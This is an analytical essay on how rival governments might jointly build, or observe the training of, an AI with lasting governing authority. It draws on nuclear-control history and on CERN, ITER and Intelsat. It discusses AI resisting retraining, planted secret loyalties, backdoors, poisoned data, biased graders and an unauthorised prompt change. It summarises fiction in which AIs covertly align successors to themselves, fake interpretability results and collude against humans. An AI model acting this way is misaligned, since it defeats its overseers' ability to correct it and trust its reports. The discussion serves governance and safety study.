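# Joint development and observation of a governing AI's training by rival states or firms

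## What a governing AI is and what observers of its training would check

A governing AI is an AI system with lasting authority over public decisions, up to and including world affairs. Two states that let an AI system decide whether each has kept a treaty, and that abide by its decision, would have one. A ministry whose officials ask a chatbot for advice but can ignore the answer does not. Nobody has built a governing AI, but some writers on AI policy propose it. If rivals took up the proposal, whoever trained the system could train it to serve themselves. Capture means that a builder has succeeded in doing this, at the expense of the purposes agreed by all members (the states or firms that are party to the arrangement). The members could guard against capture by training the system together, or by having some members train it while the others watch.

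The idea has a precursor in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency need not be a machine. A governing AI might amount to a singleton if it had authority over world affairs, but not if it only administered a fisheries treaty.

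In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, an American and a Chinese AI system negotiate a treaty and then design a governing AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 is designed to keep enforcing the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it, and both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The Chinese government sees a decoy treaty, while the White House knows the real terms, under which the Chinese system has betrayed its own government. Each country checks that the other is installing the agreed chips, but Chinese officials have no independent way to learn what Consensus-1 will enforce.

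The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that story, followed it in 2026 with a hopeful counterpart, *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China first put auditors into each other's data centres. Around 2040, they hand AI systems the "sovereignty layer" of government, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan. Humans keep the "policy layer". A president still runs day-to-day affairs, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and blocks a launch ordered during a coup. The plan makes the handover conditional on great certainty that the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people intended for them. Rival governments would each need to reach that certainty about a system that the other may have helped develop.

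### Why the training matters more than a product's

When users complain about a chatbot's bad habit, the company that released it can retrain and replace the model because it has kept authority over its product. The members of a governing AI would have given up some of their authority, and they might discover a preference planted during training only after the handover, when it is hardest to correct.

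Neither side would trust a treaty enforcer that the other could quietly retrain, so both have reason to want one that resists retraining, as Consensus-1 does. But that resistance also protects any preference a builder planted. Requiring unanimous consent for retraining would help only a little, since the member that benefits from the planted preference could withhold its vote.

Retraining might also fail. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) recounts work by Hubinger and colleagues on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. They found that backdoors can survive later safety training, and that training a model against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour can hide a backdoor without removing it. Those backdoors were planted deliberately in a laboratory, and no one has followed a planted preference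 through years of real use. Still, the findings give members little reason to count on fixing a model after it has been trained.

### How a training run produces a model

A training run is the process that produces a model, from first training on text to the last adjustment of its behaviour. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

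The longest stage is usually pre-training, or training on text. Engineers collect an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code, and software cuts it into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then compares this guess with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the right answer:

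penalty = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The software adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly. It has absorbed facts, styles and attitudes from the text, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions.

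Developers next train the model on examples of wanted behaviour, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People, or other models, write good answers to a range of requests, and the software applies the same arithmetic to this much smaller collection. The developers usually work from a written statement of how the model should behave, often called a specification or "spec".

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called a reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that tests whether code runs, a person, or a second model that imitates people's judgements. A governing AI's grader would probably be a person or a model, because much of the AI's work would be weighing claims that no program can mark right or wrong.

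Throughout the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Observers can also compare successive checkpoints. If two differ by more than the logged training can explain, somebody did something between them that was not logged. The last checkpoint holds the final weights, but they are final only by decision, since anyone with a copy and enough chips can resume training.

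Developers write very little of the model's behaviour by hand, so inspecting the finished model is not enough to verify it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a modified line of code in conventional software, whereas poisoned training examples can bias a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues more broadly that a company can write a spec and train a model on it, but cannot check whether the model has internalised the spec or merely appears to follow it so far. Methods for looking inside models have improved, but members would be unwise to grant lasting authority after examining only the final weights, and would also want to know what went into training them.

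### Data, objectives and changes

The form of capture that most worries researchers is a hidden loyalty, a trained disposition, concealed from the other members, to favour some party. The research literature usually calls this a "secret loyalty", which Lamerton and Roger describe as a model covertly advancing the interests of a specific principal, the party it serves, while appearing to operate normally. Banerjee and Aarne describe a range that starts with a general political slant, which they consider the least worrying because ordinary tests find it fairly easily. Backdoors with a fixed trigger come next, and sophisticated loyalties are at the far end. A sophisticated loyalty needs no trigger because the model works toward the attacker's goals across many kinds of situation. In June 2026 they judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire both in the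 near future.

Even the crude forms would be dangerous in a governing AI. A slight slant in a consumer chatbot is one of many influences on its users, but the same slant in a system that settles boundary disputes would change where the boundaries are drawn. An observer looking for any of these forms would have to verify three things.

**The data** are all the text and examples from which the model learns. Suppose one member of a joint project contributes its diplomatic archives after adding several thousand forged memoranda in which other governments concede its claim to a strait. The forgeries look like the genuine documents, and the model comes to treat the claim as settled. Outsiders who contribute nothing to the project can attempt something similar. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories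 that fed into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. This created a weakness in the model rather than a loyalty, but one person outside the company did it alone.

**The objectives** are the written purposes of the system and the graders that turn those purposes into rewards. A grader might score proposed settlements of water disputes from 0 to 10 and secretly add half a point whenever a settlement favours the host, the member on whose territory or premises the training takes place. When one proposal is much better than another, half a point does not change the ranking, so a tester who tries only easy cases would miss the bonus. In close cases, where reasonable people would disagree, the bonus decides which proposal wins, and over many thousands of rounds the model learns to favour the host in such cases. The written purposes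 can be abused too. In *AI 2027*, a few executives and security staff could insert secret loyalties through the Spec, the document that states the models' purposes, so that the models work for this small group while still professing obedience to the company and government. The scenario's oversight committee responds by requiring its full membership to approve any change to the Spec and by giving all its members access to the logs of every interaction with the models.

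**The changes** are anything staff do to the run after it starts, such as swapping a batch of data, restarting from an earlier checkpoint or adding a round of fine-tuning. An engineer might load the newest checkpoint, train it for an hour on a few thousand examples that favour one member, save it under the old name and leave all of this out of the log. An observer who checked only the agreed data and the agreed grader would find nothing wrong, because both would still be in place.

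In a similar real incident, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised modification to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The statement said the modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI already had a review process for such changes and admitted that it had failed to stop this one. The modification changed only the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each user's message, and not the weights. It drew attention because Grok began to offer theories about "white genocide" in public, and xAI could reverse it once the cause was known. A saboteur who altered the weights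 of a governing AI would presumably aim for something less conspicuous.

### Joint development and observer regimes

In joint development, the members own and carry out one training run through a common organisation, the joint project. Their staff work together to choose the data, write the graders and operate the machines. According to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research group Forethought, such a project should be politically feasible and hold at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). It should also avoid leaving any single country in control of superintelligence, the far more capable AI that might follow.

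Under an observer regime, some parties train the AI while others watch. The draft treaty described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and ban those above 10²⁴. A council that starts with the United States and China and acts only by unanimous consensus would approve inspections of suspected breaches, called challenge inspections. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, so its thresholds are based on the size of a run. A run well below them could still produce an AI loyal to one member.

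Other proposals would let observers see more. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, existing companies would keep training models, but in data centres that both governments can audit. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has called for companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then see the data, the objectives and the log of changes, but they could not examine the finished model's weights to confirm that these came from the run they had watched.

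A joint project lets every member see the training from inside, but it also gives each member's staff the opportunity to plant something in the AI. When a single host trains the AI and the others observe, the observers have fewer suspects to watch but depend on the host for what they see. Embedded observers, outsiders who work inside the training organisation during the run, get a view closer to that of a joint project's members. AI companies began to try them in 2026.

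### False clean reports and false alarms

An observer can miss a violation or report one that did not happen. A clean report is an observer's statement that it found no violation within the access it had. If the run was captured anyway, a clean report is worse than no report, because members may rely on it when they hand over authority. An observer that raises a false alarm stops honest work and accuses the host of bad faith. The false alarm may also give a member that regrets the agreement an excuse to leave. Lamerton and Roger ran into both problems in the laboratory. Their audits often missed loyalties they had planted, and some models they had never tampered with gave answers that looked loyal.

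With a given method, reducing missed captures tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Because capture is rare, alarms are also hard to interpret. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 training runs are captured, and a check catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. The check raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of alarms are right, which is a reason to investigate before accusing anyone. Of the 933 clean reports, just 2 are false. If the check caught only 10 per cent of captured runs, 18 of its 949 clean reports would be false. A clean report would then lower the members' estimate of the chance of capture only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

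Nobody can replace these figures with real ones, because there is no population of governing AIs to count. A builder who knows how the check works will also choose a method of capture that the check tends to miss, so a detection rate measured on one kind of planted loyalty may overstate how often the check would find another kind.

### The evidence available

No governing AI exists, and no rival states have ever jointly watched a training run. The nearest diplomatic development came in May 2026, when the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Ahead of a session planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two sides to discuss loss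 of control over AI models and cautioned against expecting a treaty.

Evidence therefore has to come from cases that resemble part of the problem. International organisations show how states share the cost and control of a large technical project: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France; and Intelsat, which built a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology and meet its aims, while granting that the stakes are higher for AGI. A governing AI would also be harder to check, because Intelsat's members could tell whether a satellite carried their calls and did not have to judge whom it would favour ten years later.

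Nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which an international agency checks that states do not divert material to weapons, are a closer match on distrust. But inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, and no instrument can yet measure a disposition in a model's weights. Experiments on finding hidden objectives study such dispositions directly, but in models that researchers altered for the purpose and with no rival government resisting the search. The company pilots with embedded observers involve real training organisations, but those firms could choose whom to admit. The scenarios and draft treaties help in working out how an arrangement might run and where it might fail, but they cannot show that a government would accept it or that it would work.

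## Deciding whether to build jointly or to inspect a national project

Governments faced a version of this choice in 1946, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how nations might control atomic energy together. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that inspectors alone could not police rival national programmes and that an international agency should own the dangerous part of the work.

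### Why the consultants preferred ownership to inspection

In 1946, the consultants began with a plan for every nation to promise not to build bombs and to let inspectors check. They gave it up because a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for a bomb. An inspector who finds a reactor therefore learns little about what its owner intends.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could staff the inspections. It cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which the host's citizens would resent. Talented scientists would not want a career spent looking for bad faith in others. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were checking and would not know what new methods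 to look for. Each nation's fear that its neighbours were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and any reactor that could supply a bomb programme, while nations and companies could do the less dangerous work themselves. This would make the inspectors' job easier. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a violation as soon as it opened, so inspectors would not have to find out what its ore was for, as they would if nations were allowed to mine. Barnard and colleagues still thought inspection was vital, but only after ownership had reduced the number of things to inspect.

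Much of this argument carries over to a governing AI. Honest and captured training runs use the same chips and the same kinds of data and staff, so confirming that a rival is training a model does not show whom the model will serve. Observers who never train models themselves would also fall behind, probably faster than the nuclear inspectors of 1946 would have.

The advantage of ownership carries over less well to AI training. If only the joint project may train a governing AI, a large training run anywhere else is clearly a violation. Inside the project, though, adding examples and adjusting graders is ordinary work, so somebody must find out whether the person who added a batch meant it to favour one member. A member can also capture a jointly trained model without removing anything from the building, whereas the Authority's plutonium became dangerous when someone took it away.

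### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties, fixed in advance, for acts such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

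Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and only afterwards consider how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

Better terms might not have won Stalin's agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from his personal archive, dates his crash programme to build a bomb to August 1945. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told an aide to Baruch that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but he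 placed these bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center cautions against reading such moves as a sign that he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

On 30 December, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

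Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the failed effort to put nuclear weapons under international control. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, and notes that a much weaker agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for future agreements that make doing so easier. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, offers the more encouraging finding that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

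The episode is weak evidence that inspection would have succeeded where ownership failed, because Sobolev rejected outside control of any kind. It is stronger evidence that the two sides disagreed over who should move first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreign surveyors. A government with the best AI would be tempted to make a similar offer, keeping its own models until the joint project had proved itself and asking everyone else to stop at once. Its rivals would probably object, as Molotov did.

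### A single permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, revive the idea of an international monopoly. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI, and everyone else's training runs would have to stay below a limit on computing power. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, would enforce the limit. Members could also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) likewise pairs the consortium with a global limit on computing power, and argues that the limit would let the consortium's researchers work without being caught in a race.

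Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to audit a system after it has been built, because an AI might improve rapidly during training. Staff at MAGIC, the central facility they propose, could watch the run and abort it at the first sign of danger. MAGIC would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and wait until it had proved them safe before building stronger ones. This is an argument against late inspection more than against inspection in general, because observers embedded in a national project could watch training just as continuously, although they could stop it only if the host had given them that power.

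Hausenloy and colleagues concede that computing power may become a poorer guide to capability as training grows more efficient, which would force MAGIC to keep lowering the limit. They also concede that a single laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many would, and mention a network of fewer than ten as an alternative. They do not address whether governments would accept a moratorium, the kind of difficulty that defeated Baruch's plan.

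MAGIC's design addresses accidents, leaks and theft, but some of its protections would make capture harder to notice. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. To protect secrets, many countries could join the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. A country outside the inner group would have given up its own advanced AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise. To guard against capture, it would need its own people in the compartments where staff choose the data and write the graders.

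*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares a shared laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It draws precedents for operating rules and decision-making from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and considers how to keep sensitive research from leaking. These laboratories are a good precedent for preventing escape, but a weaker one for preventing a colleague from altering the product to benefit his own government.

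### CERN or IAEA

In public debate, the joint laboratory is usually called a "CERN for AI", and the main alternative is an "IAEA for AI", an inspection agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for something like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has at different times called for both. "CERN for AI" has at least three meanings: a merger of the leading companies into one international developer, a new public laboratory that would compete with them, and a research centre that would study and test models built elsewhere.

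Some advocates of an AI treaty call joint development a distraction. They argue that a merger combined with a pause would do the most for safety, but that the companies will never agree to it. A new laboratory is more realistic, in their view, but would start two or three generations behind the leaders, and a research centre with no power over the companies would not change what they do. These critics think AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then set up an agency to verify compliance. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties strengthened its controls over time. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same protocol as a precedent for MAGIC, so it does little to settle the dispute.

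The criticism that joint development is a distraction is weaker for a governing AI. An agency that enforces red lines checks that nobody has built a forbidden system, but it does not produce a system that rivals would trust with public decisions. If rivals want such a system, somebody has to train it. The critics are still right that enforcement is needed, because if the members of a joint project refused all inspection at home, they could not tell whether one of them was secretly training a competing system.

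A more serious objection is that a joint builder may be no safer than a national one. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, it makes no difference who builds it. Opponents of MAGIC's exemption from the cap on computing power argue that if exceeding the cap is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too, and if the cap is so low that exceeding it is harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own urgent projects. MAGIC's supporters can reply that a sole developer has no competitor to beat, so it can stop without falling behind. That is a real advantage over a race, provided that the moratorium holds and the members do not grow impatient for the benefits.

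A monopoly also removes one way of noticing capture. If two countries each trained a model to settle treaty disputes, other countries could give both models the same thousand cases and study those on which the models disagreed. The models might share some biases, but the comparison would have a fair chance of revealing a bias in favour of one builder. If a joint project were the only developer, its members would have no independent model to compare with theirs unless they paid for a second training run with separate staff.

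### A successor built under joint watch

Rivals might not have to trust each other's existing systems. Wei Dai reports an argument, attributed to Tim Freeman, that agents that distrust each other could jointly observe the construction of a replacement and hand over their powers to it when it was finished. Each would need to check only a process it had watched from the beginning, rather than examine the other agent, whose history might conceal something.

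For governments, building the AI jointly from the start would mean training it from random weights instead of adapting a model that one side had already trained. Even then, if one side's existing model wrote the example answers or graded the new model's answers, its preferences could pass into the new model while both sides watched. Observation also helps only if the observers understand what they are seeing.

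*AI 2027* shows how this could fail when AI systems do the building. Consensus-1 appears in both of the story's endings. The treaty with the decoy text comes from the "slowdown" ending. In the "race" ending, both governments believe they have made peace, but Consensus-1 serves neither of them and instead carries out a bargain between the American and Chinese AI systems. It later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

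The deception in the race ending starts well before the treaty, when an AI called Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, at an American company. The company has about ten human alignment researchers, while Agent-4 has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 is supposed to make Agent-5 follow the company's Spec, but instead makes it protect Agent-4. Most of this work happens in plain sight, because aligning an AI to Agent-4 takes very similar research to aligning it to the Spec. The staff can read all the code but cannot understand it. Agent-5 later builds a fake tool for inspecting a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then falsely labels the thoughts benign.

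A Chinese observer in that building would have seen everything the American staff saw and understood it no better. Each government might instead ask its own AI to check the other's work. This also fails in the story, because the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds that cooperation implausible because the two systems are so unequal in power and would find it hard to negotiate. If that is right, a rival's AI might make a good auditor, but a government that relied on one would be taking a large risk based on a guess about how AI systems bargain.

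Limiting AI systems' share of the development work would be safer. Members could agree that only models that people can check may write training examples or code, and that training will go no faster than staff from each side can follow. Those limits would slow the project and probably make the resulting AI less capable, and a member that trusted its own AI would push to relax them.

### Comparing the options

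Building jointly and inspecting a national project differ in what rivals learn from one another, what a cheating party can hide, who can leave with a working model, and how soon work can start.

Members of a joint project would learn more than observers of a national one, because their staff would do the work together. Acheson (1946), in the letter that accompanied the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable nation as much as a year of a five-year bomb programme. His committee proposed disclosing information in stages, with the construction of the bomb last. A joint AI project could also release information in stages, but staff who had carried out one large training run would know how to carry out another, even if their government left the project. A country that is behind therefore has a reason to want a joint project,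 and the leader has a reason to prefer inspectors.

Secret training outside the agreed site is easiest to recognise when there is a sole developer, because any large run elsewhere breaks the rules whatever its purpose. Small runs are less clearly violations, yet they could be enough to skew a model's behaviour. Within the agreed site, a national host might keep a second, false set of logs to show inspectors. This would be harder in a joint project, because the host would have to deceive colleagues from rival countries who use the same machines every day, but those colleagues would also have chances to tamper.

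The safeguard against theft proposed for atomic plants in 1946 was a good one, but it does not work for AI. The planners wanted to spread the international Authority's plants among nations so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no lasting advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to matter in a war, which would give the others time to respond. Baruch estimated 12 months for a first bomb, or less if the country had prepared in secret. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable chips, and copying them leaves the originals in place. Giving every member a copy would keep them equal but would also let each retrain its own version. In a national project, the host does not need to steal the model because it already has it.

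A stolen copy of a governing AI would not have the original's authority, since the other members could refuse to obey it. But the thief could privately test arguments on the copy until some persuaded it, then use those arguments on the original.

Inspection could start sooner than a joint project, because training runs already exist and some companies have begun to let in embedded observers. A joint project would first need a charter, a site, staff and chips. MAGIC would also need a worldwide moratorium, although Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a small group of other countries could begin with national moratoriums.

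On balance, rivals should begin by inspecting national training runs and reserve joint construction for the governing AI itself. Early inspections would give them practice while revealing relatively few secrets. Because the governing AI would have lasting authority, they should want a share in building it, not just a host's permission to inspect. The leader may pull further ahead during the inspections and then see no reason to share the final run, so the rivals would need to settle the terms of the joint project before inspections began.

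### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to something much smaller. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The main difference is that Washington uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". Both announcements set the next exchange for November at the latest. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes the agreement as part of an eight-point consensus reached during the visit, which also produced a tariff deal. A trade dispute could therefore endanger the AI agreement.

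Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss technical cooperation or comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to as much as the relationship allowed. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead in AI, which seems to rule out a joint project for now.

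*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that by 11 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established and the incident channel as still being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That exchange could give their specialists a first chance to agree on what makes a good test, though it would not give either side access to the other's training runs.

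## Setting members, votes, contributions and site

Rivals that chose to build a governing AI together would need a charter to settle who may join, how much each vote counts, what each member pays, where the training takes place and who owns the finished model. The founders of CERN, ITER and Intelsat answered these questions for large technical projects, but none of them was building a system that would later judge the members.

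### Who joins

Governments have found it quicker to start with a few friendly countries. In August 1962, the United States passed a law committing it to a global satellite system, which became Intelsat. Within a month it had decided to exclude the United Nations and developing countries from the talks. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. They also wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country. They negotiated with Canada, Japan, Australia and a bloc of European countries, and the parties signed interim agreements two years after the law passed. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system in 1971, which remained small.

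The main rivals would both have to be founders of a governing AI, because it could settle disputes between them only if both accepted its rulings. A satellite, by contrast, carries telephone calls whether or not Moscow helped to build it. Including the rivals from the start would probably make the talks take much longer than two years.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the consent of every existing member to admit a new one, and ITER has the same rule. Rivals would want this rule too, because it stops a majority from admitting its allies to gain votes.

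A country's formal status can decide whether it keeps its access in a crisis. Russia was never a member of CERN, although its institutes worked on all four large experiments at CERN's main accelerator, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. It had observer status, which CERN suspended on 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russian scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement that renewed every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that it would let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. Roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access, Chemistry World (2024) reported, although CERN made an exception for one nuclear-physics laboratory.

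At ITER, by contrast, Russia is a full member, and ITER (2026) still listed it among the governments at the June 2026 council meeting. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia's partners would have had to replace the reactor parts it supplies. But CERN's council gave the war as its reason, not the conduct of Russian physicists at the laboratory. A government observing a rival's training run under a renewable agreement could likewise lose access during a crisis, when it most needed to know what the rival was training. Its access would be safer if it were a full member, or if neither side could end the observation agreement before the run finished.

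### How members weight their votes

Each member state of CERN has one vote. A simple majority of those voting settles most questions, but two thirds of all members must agree to appoint or dismiss a director-general, and an amendment to the convention needs written acceptance from every member. Contributions depend on average net national income over three years, so a large economy pays far more than a small one for the same vote. A member that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote until it pays, unless two thirds of the members excuse it.

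ITER's members have votes in proportion to what they contribute. According to ITER, Europe contributes 45.6 per cent of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States contribute 9.1 per cent each. If a bare majority were enough, Europe and any one partner could outvote the other five. The council sets the actual threshold in its rules of procedure. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires unanimity for many decisions, including appointing the director-general, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares, admitting a member and altering the voting system itself.

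Technical documents are not on that list. ITER must build its reactor to a design that the members accepted in the treaty, but if the council cannot reach consensus on a supplement to the design, it can adopt one by weighted vote. This is reasonable for a reactor because all seven members want it to work. For a governing AI, the technical documents would include the graders' scoring rules, so a charter copied from ITER's would let members change what the AI learns to prefer by weighted vote, even though hiring a director would require unanimity.

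Intelsat's founders tied votes to use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls, and the founders also counted its domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, so it began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. The interim agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. Forethought notes that the members took most decisions unanimously.

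The American majority was temporary. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in February 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat, the American company that had managed the satellites, had handed that work to Intelsat by 1979. The Europeans had accepted poor terms in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

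This bargain would be bad for the weaker members of a governing AI project. Satellites wear out, so a country that gained votes in 1973 could help choose the next ones. But the members of an AI project might train the model once and then give it lasting authority. If the leading country held a majority while they wrote the objectives and trained the model, the others would gain their extra votes after the decision they cared about most.

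### Paying in money or in parts

ITER's members make about nine tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings for the site in the south of France, and the rest in cash. Each member orders what it contributes through its own agency, so engineers and manufacturers from all seven members learn to build parts of a fusion reactor. The members also share the intellectual property that the project generates. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Europe's agency, working with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, finished the last of the European sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. A Chinese-led consortium coordinates the international team that installs the sections, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*, an article on the Chinese technology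 news site IT之家. Rival powers can evidently work together on a machine for many years.

Dividing the work also creates more places where one supplier's part has to fit another's. Seven suppliers can form 21 pairs, and an error too small to matter within one part can cause serious trouble where two parts join. In July 2023, ITER's engineers had to lift an installed module back out of the reactor because the surfaces to be welded to its neighbours were the wrong shape and pipes that cool its heat shield had cracked. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026), a Polish account of the assembly, reports that the module took about six months to dismantle. A single supplier could also have produced cracked pipes, but mismatched surfaces are a typical hazard of divided work. When the team lowered the seventh of the nine modules into place in November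 2026, the gap to the modules on either side was as narrow as 48 millimetres, and the 30-metre descent took four hours.

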